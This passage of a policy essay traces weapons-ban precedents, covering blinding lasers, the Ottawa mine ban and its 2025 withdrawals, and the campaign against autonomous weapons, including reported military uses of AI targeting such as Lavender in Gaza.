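The claim about use is harder to check. American military intelligence considered it "highly probable" that lasers injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, and possible that troops had turned tank rangefinders and other lasers on the enemy to blind them. Nobody has confirmed this. In February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of blinding a Philippine crew with a laser (Radio Free Asia, *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser*, 2023). The blindness was temporary and the two countries were not at war, so it was not a clear breach. An accurate version of the claim is that no state has been confirmed to have used a purpose-built laser to blind people permanently in war.

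A clean record is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because Perry found few senior officers who thought blinding useful or appropriate, and giving up a weapon an army hardly wants takes little restraint. The cancellations are better evidence. The United States stopped the LCMS within weeks of ordering it, and Doswald-Beck reports signs that Norinco took its laser off the market. Both decisions came before the protocol was legally binding on anyone.

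Armies are using much more powerful lasers against drones. In February 2026 the US military used a laser in Texas to shoot down a drone belonging to its own government's border agency after misidentifying it (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). In August it used a laser to destroy three drones that it attributed to Mexican cartels (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). The head of the US Navy has since ordered faster delivery of high-energy lasers to sailors (Ceder, 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*).

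Article 1 does not forbid these weapons, because their makers design them to burn aircraft. They could still blind a pilot or a bystander in the path of the beam or its reflection. As their use spreads, accidental blindings could become more common even if every state obeys the ban, and Article 2's duty to take feasible precautions will matter more than it did in 1995.

### A disputed model for autonomous weapons

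Campaigners against autonomous weapons like this precedent because governments acted before the weapon was in general use. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum for CCW delegates, draws several parallels between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Both offend the public conscience, threaten civilians and would spread to armed groups and repressive governments. In both cases lawyers disagreed about what existing law allowed, and a treaty could settle the question. Governments also worried in 1995 that a ban would hamper useful lasers, but armies still use lasers to guide weapons and surgeons still use them to correct eyesight.

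The memorandum concedes that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon that would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that could. It concludes that this difference makes a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, answered within weeks. She drew on her own historical study and a similar one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Blinding lasers met many of them. States knew exactly what they were giving up, had other ways to do the same job and could keep all their other lasers. Crootof thinks only one of the twelve, the support of campaigners, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons are already in use, can react faster than any person and have no agreed definition. An inspector would also struggle to tell whether a weapon had chosen its own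 target.

Human Rights Watch mostly argued that governments should ban autonomous weapons, while Crootof argued about whether they would. A weapon's power to transform war can be a good reason to ban it and also the reason states refuse. Events have so far favoured Crootof's prediction. In November 2026, eleven years after the exchange, another CCW review conference ended without opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status. Still, the United States had also opposed a laser protocol in January 1995 and accepted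 one that October, so opposition in the CCW can end quickly when a government decides it does not need the weapon.

The two campaigns also relied on different kinds of argument. Much of the 2015 memorandum concerns what machines would do badly, such as telling civilians from soldiers or weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The case against blinding lasers had little need for such claims, because the injury would be unacceptable even if the laser hit the right person. The memorandum's closest equivalent is its objection to letting a machine decide to kill anyone at all. Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners to put that kind of argument first.

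## The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the self-destructing mine

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. In December 1997, two years after governments banned blinding lasers, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids such mines completely. Opponents of blinding lasers had objected mainly to what the weapon did when it worked, while opponents of mines objected mainly that they went off under civilians as well as soldiers and stayed active after the war ended. Arms makers had already found a way to fix the second problem, by building mines that destroy themselves after a set time.

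### What campaigners found wrong with mines

Jody Williams coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. In a talk published by Santa Clara University as *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, she explained why the campaign targeted mines. Once the soldier who laid a mine has walked away, it will explode under an enemy soldier or a grandmother collecting firewood. The mine, which Williams called "the eternal sentry", also stays armed when the war ends.

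Both complaints are capability-contingent. A mine that exploded only under enemy soldiers would answer the complaint about the grandmother, and a mine that went dead when the fighting stopped would answer the complaint about peacetime. Williams called the second problem the crux. She accepted that an army might justify a mine for the day of a battle, or even for two months of battle. Her argument therefore relied mostly on the fault that was easier to correct, because a timer is much simpler than a sensor that recognises soldiers.

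Some opponents also objected to what mines do to soldiers. The treaty's preamble cites the rule against unnecessary suffering as well as the rule that civilians must be distinguished from combatants. Better engineering would do little to answer the objection about suffering, but the campaign focused mainly on civilian deaths and injuries.

### A mine with a time limit

In May 1996, seven months after adopting the ban on blinding lasers, the members of the CCW adopted the Amended Mines Protocol. Under *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), an army that scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery may use only self-destructing ones. It may place longer-lasting mines by hand, but normally only inside a fenced and marked area that soldiers watch. Before abandoning the area, it must clear these mines or hand that job to another state's forces.

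A self-destructing mine that meets the protocol's standard has two safeguards. A mechanism blows the mine up after a set time. If that fails, a part the mine needs to work, such as a battery, runs down permanently. The explosive stays in the ground, but a footstep should no longer set it off.

The protocol's technical annex allows at most 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the back-up included, at most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Both limits apply to how makers design and build the mines, and a government could delay compliance by up to nine years for mines it already had.

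### What is left of 10,000 mines

If an army lays 10,000 mines that only just meet these limits, 1,000 will remain unexploded in the ground after 30 days, and 10 will still work after 120 days. If none of the 1,000 explodes late, dead batteries must have disabled the other 990.

In 2020 Pentagon officials made a much stronger claim, putting the chance that an American anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020). At that rate, an army could lay sixteen minefields of 10,000 mines each and expect about one mine in total to remain live.

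The size of the stockpile matters too. The United States had 8.4 million mines of one self-destructing type, the artillery-fired ADAM, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Bush Administration's Landmine Policy*.

| Failure rate | Out of 10,000 mines | Out of 8.4 million mines |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol limit: 10% not self-destructed after 30 days | 1,000 | 840,000 |
| Protocol limit: 1 in 1,000 working after 120 days | 10 | 8,400 |
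| Pentagon claim: 6 in a million active after the set period | 0.06 | about 50 |

The Pentagon's figure is about 167 times lower than the protocol's limit for working mines, but the two are not directly comparable. The protocol's limit is the highest share of mines that may still work at a fixed date, while the Pentagon's figure describes its own weapons at the end of whatever period it had set. The protocol's percentages also count only activated mines. Human Rights Watch points out that some mines fail to arm, and these still leave explosive in the ground.

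Low failure rates do not make the land usable straight away. In the minefield that just meets the protocol's limits, 990 of the 1,000 leftover mines are dead after 120 days, but a farmer cannot tell which ten are live, and people clearing the field have to treat all 1,000 as dangerous. The protocol makes this work easier by requiring every anti-personnel mine to give a metal detector as strong a signal as eight grammes of iron.

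### The weeks when the mine is armed

Self-destruction can largely answer the complaint that mines stay armed after a war, but not the complaint that they go off under soldiers and children alike. A child who steps on a mine set to self-destruct after 30 days will still set it off on the third day.

Counting mine-days (one mine armed for one day) gives an estimate of how much of the danger each complaint covers. Ten thousand ordinary mines that stay armed for ten years produce 36.5 million mine-days. Ten thousand self-destructing mines that all blow up on day 30 produce 300,000, a reduction of more than 99%. Ten mines that failed to self-destruct would take 82 years to add another 300,000. Nearly all the remaining danger therefore comes from mines working as intended, and a more reliable timer would hardly reduce it.

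A shorter timer would reduce the number of mine-days. Human Rights Watch lists timers of four hours to fifteen days for the American mines of 2004, and 10,000 mines with four-hour timers produce fewer than 1,700 mine-days.

Mine-days are only a rough guide to harm, because they leave out how many people walk over the ground. Civilians often flee a battle and come back when it ends, so a day after the war may well be more dangerous than a day during it. That strengthens the case for self-destructing mines. But an army that believes its mines will be harmless in a month may lay more of them, and closer to places where people live. It would have to lay more than 120 times as many 30-day mines to cancel the reduction in the example, which seems unlikely. Anyone who cares only about total casualties therefore has a strong reason to prefer self-destructing mines to ordinary ones, but not to prefer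 them to having no mines, which is what the campaign wanted.

### Why negotiators at Oslo refused an exception

The CCW works by consensus, so a few states that wanted to keep their mines could block anything stricter than the 1996 protocol. More than 40 governments already favoured a complete ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a meeting in Ottawa by inviting every government back before the end of 1997 to sign a ban treaty. Austria wrote a draft, and on 1 September 1997 negotiators met in Oslo to settle the text.

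*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes the talks from inside the ICRC's delegation. Only states that had formally endorsed the aim of a comprehensive ban could vote. If they could not agree, a two-thirds majority could decide. Governments that opposed a ban could attend as observers but could not block it.

The United States was a full participant and asked for three exceptions. It wanted to keep anti-personnel mines that were combined with anti-vehicle mines in mixed systems, and to exempt mines it stored in states joining the treaty. It also wanted an exception for Korea, where American troops help defend the South. The other delegations discussed Korea at length but refused all three requests.

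According to Human Rights Watch, the Americans also argued for a general exception for self-destructing mines, which they said did not endanger civilians, and sent a team of generals to persuade their closest allies. Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's work on arms, explained in 2004 why the generals had failed. He said the mines sometimes failed to self-destruct, and armies usually scattered them in large numbers over areas too big to map or mark. While active, they were as indiscriminate as any other mine. Many governments also thought it unacceptable for rich countries to keep expensive mines while telling poorer ones to give up cheap ones.

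Goose was campaigning against American policy, so he may have given some of these reasons more weight than the delegates did. Better technology would also affect each reason differently. A more reliable mechanism would resolve the complaint about failures, but resolving the complaint about indiscriminate harm would require a mine that could identify its victim. The complaint about fairness is principled, since it would stand even if the expensive mines worked perfectly, and it would weaken only if they became cheap enough for everyone.

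Australia made a more ambitious proposal, to exempt any mine whose effects could be limited to combatants. This would have directly addressed the complaint about the grandmother. The conference rejected it too, partly because nobody knew of such a mine or of anyone developing one. That reason would no longer hold once somebody built one. But the delegates did not write that reason into the treaty, so a government with such a mine would still have to persuade the other members to amend the text, or leave the treaty.

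### "Never under any circumstances"

Austria's first draft prohibited the use of anti-personnel mines because they were "excessively injurious" and had "indiscriminate effects". Some governments disliked the implication that they had been breaking international law whenever they used mines. Austria removed the reasons, and members of the treaty now undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer the weapon.

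Nobody seems to have made this change with better mines in mind, but it means the ban covers them too. If the rule had forbidden mines because of their indiscriminate effects, a government with a more selective mine could have argued that the rule did not cover that mine. The preamble still mentions the principles behind the ban, but it doesn't make the ban conditional on them.

The treaty's definition works in the same way, covering any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It specifies what sets the mine off, not how well it works or how long it lasts, so a mine with a four-hour self-destruct timer is as illegal as one with no timer. The 1996 protocol had covered only mines "primarily" designed to work this way. The ICRC feared that a government would claim some other primary purpose for a mine it wanted to keep, and the negotiators dropped the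 word. They did exempt anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that detonate the mine when someone tampers with it, and the ICRC said it would watch for versions that a person could set off by accident.

The treaty's definition covers only mines that are triggered by the victim, so it does not count a charge that a soldier sets off while watching the target. Engineers can therefore still build a weapon that serves some of a mine's purposes, as long as a person decides when it explodes.

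The negotiators also refused to make an exception for emergencies. One government proposed letting states use mines temporarily in "exceptional circumstances for its national security". The others rejected this because they thought it would undermine the whole treaty. Several states tried to delete the article that forbids reservations or to add a wartime exception to it, but they also failed.

The terms of withdrawal were harder to settle. Some governments wanted no right to withdraw, because a state was most likely to use it during a war, when the treaty mattered most. Under the compromise, a member can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to give notice at least six months before the invasion begins.

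### What the treaty achieved

The treaty came into force on 1 March 1999. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear their minefields, though badly affected countries can ask for more time. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) takes its figures from *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. By the campaign's count, 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

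The destroyed stockpiles are the clearest sign that the treaty changed what governments did, because an army that wasn't worried about breaking a rule would have little reason to destroy millions of working mines. Clearance is harder to credit to the treaty, because MAG, a charity that removes mines, began work in 1989 and would presumably have continued without it. In 2025 clearance teams around the world destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines and made 163 square kilometres of land safe, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

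The ban also seems to have affected countries that never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines in those years and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It gave none to other countries until 2024. China and Russia also never joined, and Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine.

### American policy and the "non-persistent" mine

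President Bill Clinton was an early supporter of a mine ban, but his government did not sign the treaty, arguing that it still needed mines in Korea. On 27 February 2004 the Bush administration abandoned the goal of joining it. Earlier American policy had treated all anti-personnel mines as weapons to be banned eventually. The new policy distinguished persistent mines, which stay armed indefinitely, from non-persistent mines, which destroy themselves. The United States promised to get rid of persistent mines, with a few uses allowed until 2010, and claimed the right to use non-persistent mines anywhere and without a time limit.

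The new distinction turned the objection about how long mines stay active into a test that American mines could pass. It did not address the objection that a mine detonates no matter who steps on it, because that objection applies equally to both kinds.

The Bush administration also argued that no other weapon could do everything a mine did. This argument for a weapon is capability-contingent because it would no longer hold if someone built a good enough substitute. Human Rights Watch notes that the Pentagon was funding work on alternatives, but since 1996 the programme had been allowed to develop replacements that the treaty would also ban.

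Barack Obama's administration moved back towards the treaty. In June 2014 it stopped producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines and said it was looking for a way to join eventually, according to Just Security. It also barred American forces from using the mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump cancelled that limit in January 2020, when the White House said the limit could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) let regional commanders use non-persistent mines anywhere in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances.

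Joe Biden's administration restored tighter limits in 2022. But in November 2024 it agreed to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and twelve days later it approved a second delivery, according to the Stimson Center. As a member of the treaty, Ukraine had promised never to acquire them.

Trump reversed Biden's policy after returning to office. On 2 December 2025, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that ordered a review within 90 days and set an interim policy until he approved a new one (Department of War, 2025). He told the reviewers he expected them to recommend, among other things, removing geographic limits on mines and giving regional commanders authority to use them. The interim policy already does both. American forces may use only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them.

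The Pentagon states its case for the improved mine most plainly in the memorandum, where it writes that non-persistent mines that reliably destroy and deactivate themselves in good time "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". The 2020 policy had the same sentence with "minimize" in place of "mitigate". "Mitigate" is a little weaker, since one can mitigate a risk without minimizing it, but nothing suggests that the Pentagon meant much by the change.

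A more substantial change concerns which mines are destroyed. In 2020 the Pentagon said it would go on destroying the persistent mines in its inactive stockpiles. Under the 2025 policy it destroys only mines that are unsafe or no longer work and keeps the rest, though it still promises not to use persistent mines in war.

The sentence about humanitarian risks also depends on how long a mine stays armed. The interim policy relies on soldiers to protect civilians during that time. They must record where the mines are, take feasible precautions and give warning "unless circumstances do not permit". Amnesty International USA's *Reversal of U.S. Landmine Ban Endangers Civilians and Undermines Human Rights Globally* (2025) replied that mines are "inherently indiscriminate", a charge that campaigners have also made against autonomous weapons. Amnesty added that mines often kill civilians long after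 a war, but this objection is much weaker against a mine that goes dead within a month than against the mines that made the campaign famous.

The 90 days ended on 2 March 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new policy since then, and in June the Quaker lobbying group FCNL still described the December policy as current. The interim rules stay in force until Hegseth replaces them.

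American policy has changed direction five times since 2004, but the mines have changed much less. The United States already had mines that destroyed themselves within fifteen days when Bush announced his policy, and it still had such mines when Obama restricted them. Better engineering can't explain these reversals, although it gave each government that wanted to keep mines an answer to part of the humanitarian objection. Those governments wanted mines for military reasons, and both the 2020 and 2025 documents begin with the dangers American forces face and what mines can do about them.

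### Five countries leave

Between 27 June and 20 August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December. Finland followed early in 2026, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five governments gave the threat from Russia as their reason for leaving. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes them citing the "security situation in our region", and UN News (2025) reports that they cited how that situation had changed since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ministers from Poland and the Baltic states had recommended leaving in a joint statement in March 2025. They asked for their forces to be free to use new weapons, but their argument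 was the danger of a Russian attack. None of these accounts mentions a government claiming that newer mines had become safe for civilians.

The timing also suggests that better mines had little to do with the withdrawals. Armies had self-destructing mines before 1997, and delegates at Oslo knew about them when they rejected the American request. If such mines had been enough to persuade the five governments, they would have had little reason to join the treaty and could have left long before 2025. They left after Russia, which uses mines heavily and has never accepted the ban, invaded nearby Ukraine.

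A self-destructing mine is worse than the old kind for some purposes. A government that wanted to keep a stretch of border mined for a year would have to lay a 30-day minefield about twelve times. Short-lived mines suit an army on the move, or one that keeps its mines in storage until an attack begins. Finland, Lithuania and Poland all planned to start making mines after leaving the treaty, according to Abramson, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the Polish and Finnish plans in the millions of mines.

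When the remaining members met in Geneva in December 2025, they were divided over how to respond. Some delegations acknowledged the five countries' security worries, while others denied that the military value of mines could outweigh the harm they do. The final report expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought too weak.

If the negotiators at Oslo had allowed self-destructing mines or temporary use in an emergency, the five countries might have stayed in the treaty while preparing to mine their borders. But every other member could then have used the same exception. The withdrawals left the ban intact for the states that stayed, though they also showed that some governments will withdraw from an unconditional ban when they think their survival is at stake.

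### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war, and a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. Instead, it told the other members in July 2025 that it was suspending the operation of the treaty. Its foreign ministry said that Russia had used anti-personnel mines "extensively" since 2014 and that their mass use since 2022 had given Russia "an asymmetric advantage".

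This is a complaint about reciprocity, and it would be just as strong if every mine on both sides were perfect. Ukraine had accepted a rule that its enemy had not, which put it at a disadvantage in battle. The Hague declarations on balloons and gas shells avoided this problem because they stopped applying once a state outside the agreement joined a war. The mine treaty has no such clause and requires its members to comply whatever the enemy does.

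The other members rejected the suspension. The final report of the Geneva meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, states that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) also calls the suspension unlawful under the treaty. By then, the campaign's researchers had found signs that Ukraine was laying new mines, some apparently from drones, and their 2026 report lists Ukraine among the users.

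Everyone except Ukraine therefore still considers it a member, and it is using a weapon that members may never use. Ukraine could have broken the rule and denied it, but it announced a suspension instead, which suggests that it still wanted a legal justification. This probably does not help the treaty, because other members at war could copy a public claim of suspension more easily than a secret violation.

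### Members and casualties in 2026

The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals. Five left and Lebanon joined, leaving 162 members. The treaty looks fairly durable because it lost so few members, but the five that left share a region and an enemy, and they include several of the members most likely to need mines in the next few years.

*Landmine Monitor 2026* counts 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84% were civilians, and half of the civilians were children. At least 1,955 people died and 4,930 were injured, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026); the records presumably do not show whether the other 44 survived. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, more than any other country for the third year running. Both its army and the militias fighting it use mines widely. Syria had 1,602, up by more than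 half, as civilians went home after the fall of the Assad government.

The five withdrawals can't have affected these numbers much, because none took effect before the last days of 2025. The report documented new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve other countries. Of the states that used them, only Ukraine had ever joined the treaty.

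Better factory-made mines could also prevent only some mine casualties. In 2024 improvised mines, which armed groups usually make themselves, killed or injured 2,077 people, compared with 1,540 for factory-made anti-personnel mines, according to MAG (2025). Even if rich armies buy mines that destroy themselves on time, a militia that builds its own from whatever explosive it can find is unlikely to add a timer and a back-up battery.

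## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2007 to 2026

Campaigners won a treaty against anti-personnel mines largely by arguing that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. When some of the same organisations began to oppose autonomous weapons, they started with the same argument. It was riskier this time because autonomous weapons, unlike mines, are built to recognise targets, and engineers can make them better at it.

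### The claim about civilians

In August 2007 the British roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote an article for the Guardian called *Robot wars are a reality*. He doubted that a robot could tell a weapon from a harmless object, and imagined one shooting a little girl who pointed her ice cream at it because she wanted to share. Two years later he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), whose members were mostly academics. In the first sentence of its founding statement, the committee warned of dangers to civilians as well as to peace and security.

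Human Rights Watch took up the subject in 2011 and published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. *Losing Humanity* called distinction "arguably the bedrock principle" of the law of war and predicted that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to follow the rules that protect civilians. Human Rights Watch also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that formed in late 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. CCW members began informal talks on the weapons in 2014.

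Human Rights Watch knew that its prediction depended on technology. Its *Making the Case* (2016) answers sixteen criticisms, the first being that the weapons might one day comply with the law. It replies that a machine would have to judge people's intentions from their tone of voice, facial expressions and body language, that better cameras and faster processors would not be enough, and that it was "not credible to assume a solution will be found". This argument is still capability-contingent, but Human Rights Watch expected it to hold for a very long time.

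Critics also suggested confining the weapons to places with few civilians, such as deserts or the deep sea. Human Rights Watch answered that armies would not stay within such limits. Defenders of cluster munitions had described using them against lone targets in empty deserts, but armies used them in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Progress in engineering would weaken this argument less, because it is a prediction about how armies behave.

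### The case for putting dignity first

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists in Germany, wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons but thought the campaign was wrong to lead with the danger to civilians. Sauer was a member of ICRAC. In their 2019 article, Rosert and Sauer showed how often campaigners and UN officials put that argument first, and traced the habit to the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, where it had worked.

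They agreed that neither existing nor foreseeable machines could recognise civilians. "Civilian" is loosely defined and depends heavily on context, so they did not think programmers could translate the concept into software. They considered a technical solution unlikely but possible, so they warned that the argument might stop holding. In 2019, opponents of a ban already kept pointing to future improvements, which drew campaigners into hypothetical disputes about engineering. The argument also gave governments a reason to settle for restrictions, such as allowing the weapons only at sea or inside marked zones.

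Their other objection was moral, and would apply even if the technology never improved. An argument based only on the risk to civilians seems to permit a machine that kills only soldiers, and Rosert and Sauer rejected this because soldiers have human dignity too. They argued that selecting and killing a person by algorithm treats that person as an object, "a data point in an automated killing machinery". They wanted campaigners to start from the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

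Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had raised the argument from human dignity in 2013, and Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross had used it since. Rosert and Sauer complained that it was repeatedly overlooked. When the CCW's expert group listed ten possible guiding principles in August 2018, five were legal and none mentioned human dignity.

They expected resistance. To people who find dignity too vague, they replied that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague as well, and the law of war relies on both. Others say that a dead soldier is dead whoever or whatever killed him. Rosert and Sauer thought it matters to the victim that someone decided on the killing, and matters even more to the society that sent the weapon, which may lose touch with its own moral limits if no soldier has to bear responsibility for killing. They conceded that dignity has little standing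 in the CCW, but pointed out that it has more in other UN forums, where a treaty might end up. (Philosophers dispute whether the dignity argument is sound.)

They have better evidence of what campaigners emphasised than of what would persuade people. They cited surveys in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. In their next article they added polling, published by the campaign, in which opponents mainly worried about crossing a moral line. These results fit their proposal, but they don't show whether a message about dignity would change more minds than one about dead civilians, or whether it would persuade a defence ministry. The mine campaign is also an awkward precedent for them, because it won a complete ban in 1997 even though self-destructing mines already existed and partly answered its argument.

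### Why the older campaigns were a poor model

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign with those against blinding lasers and mines. Rosert and Sauer looked at how each campaign described the problem, whom it recruited and pressured, and where it sought an agreement.

By May 2020 the new campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and governments credited it with getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda. Campaigners found it much harder to describe the problem than to recruit members. Anyone can picture blindness or a lost leg, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, because almost any weapon could be made to choose its own targets. In 2020 campaigners had no photographs of victims and no casualty figures. The phrase "killer robots" attracted journalists but also made the weapons sound like science fiction, which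 helped governments that wanted to call the talks premature.

Rosert and Sauer thought the phrase also hid a deeper problem. Autonomy is a function that an operator can use for one task and switch off for the next. A drone that picks its own targets may look identical to one that a pilot steers. Autonomous weapons are therefore harder to define in a treaty than mines or blinding lasers, because they may differ from other weapons only in how people use them. They also do not necessarily break the existing law of war. They do violate the principle of meaningful human control, but that principle was not yet a binding rule.

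Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended replacing the ban with a duty on governments to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever the weapon. Negotiators could then stop arguing over which machines count as autonomous. The campaign had already begun to move this way in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty. Rosert and Sauer admitted that the concept of meaningful human control was "still quite fuzzy", so some of the arguing would probably shift to what makes control meaningful.

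If people must supervise a weapon because it makes mistakes, the case for supervision weakens as the mistakes become rarer. Fewer mistakes do not weaken the case if the reason for supervision is that only people should decide to kill.

Finally, they advised campaigners to stay in the CCW for the time being, because only 30 of its members supported a ban and no government was leading the effort as Canada had led the one against mines. But they urged supporters to press for majority decisions, noting that the convention does not require consensus.

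The comparison supports only part of this advice. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that it cannot rank the ingredients of a successful campaign or show which combinations are enough. Both older campaigns succeeded, and without a failed one to compare them with, it is hard to know whether the features they shared made any difference.

### How far the argument moved

Human Rights Watch had started to reorder its case before either article appeared. In 2016 it presented the legal dangers first, then the lack of anyone to hold accountable, and then moral outrage. In a 2018 report on the Martens Clause, it began with the objection that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines crosses "a moral red line", and put the difficulty of complying with the law second. It added that even a machine that adequately protected human life would be incapable of respecting human dignity. The Martens Clause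 concerns humanity and public conscience, so a report on it was likely to stress morality and may exaggerate the change.

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has since adopted the term "digital dehumanisation". On its website, it explains this as "how technology reduces human value and why human control must stay central", and calls for new law to ensure human control over force. This position is close to what Rosert and Sauer had recommended, although the campaign may well have reached it independently.

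The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses similar language. *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), published during the November conference, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". A few days later the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that human control must set the limits of warfare, whatever the technology (speech published by ICRC, 2026).

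Human Rights Watch still led with the older warning about civilians in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), saying they would be "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies" if governments failed to act. This can be read as an argument from competence, since the danger comes from technology that is advancing. But Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots have also warned that the weapons may behave unpredictably and make fatal errors, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). This objection is still capability-contingent, but it is easier to defend than a flat claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, because a weapon with a good average record can still fail badly in conditions its makers never tested.

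Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, used both kinds of argument in the prohibitions he proposed (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). He wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would include even a perfectly accurate weapon. He also wanted to ban systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. That ban would no longer apply to a system if engineers made it understandable, predictable and controllable enough.

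The campaign's demands have changed more than its warnings. It now asks mostly for human control, a rule that could apply to any machine, but its case for urgency still rests largely on the danger to civilians.

### What autonomous targeting can do in war

Drones in Ukraine often lose contact with their pilots because the enemy jams the radio link. Developers responded with software that steers the drone for the last part of its flight, after the pilot has chosen a target. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated that drones succeed 10 to 20% of the time under manual control and around 70 to 80% of the time with autonomous navigation, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These are rough estimates, not results from a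 controlled trial, but the difference is very large.

These success rates measure whether a drone reaches the target its pilot picked, which has little to do with telling military targets from civilian ones. Suppose pilots send out 100 drones and choose the wrong target for five of them. With a success rate of 15%, the drones hit about 14 of the 95 correct targets and fewer than one of the five wrong ones. At 75%, they hit about 71 correct targets and nearly four wrong ones. The software makes a hit five times as likely whether the pilot chose the right target or the wrong one.

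The best-known accuracy figure for identifying people comes from Gaza, where software drew up lists for human officers. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers on a system called Lavender, which had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said a manual check of several hundred names had found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

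If the officers' account is right, humans had formal control but little real control, and the error rate was far too high for anyone to claim that the machine had solved the problem of distinction. Even a correct match would not have settled whether an attack was lawful, because the person might have been wounded or surrounded by civilians.

American forces have since used AI on a larger scale. They used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post investigation that InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) summarises. The figure reflects the system's speed, but not how many of the targets it identified correctly.

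Fully autonomous attacks seem less common than these examples might suggest. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widely used.

Whether the claim of incapacity is outdated therefore depends on the task. Machines can follow a target that a person has chosen, and they could attack certain distinctive objects long before the current advances in AI. Rosert and Sauer gave the example of the Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks radars by their signals without human supervision. The claim that a machine cannot find any lawful target is false.

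The claim is still unresolved for the tasks that Human Rights Watch stressed in 2016, such as telling a fighter from a civilian, noticing a surrender or weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. No army appears to have published a measured error rate for any of these tasks in combat. A fair comparison would also need reliable figures for how often soldiers misjudge people under fire, which are hard to find. AI is improving so fast that campaigners would be unwise to assume machines will keep failing at these tasks, but governments have not shown that machines succeed at them.

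### What the United States and Russia removed

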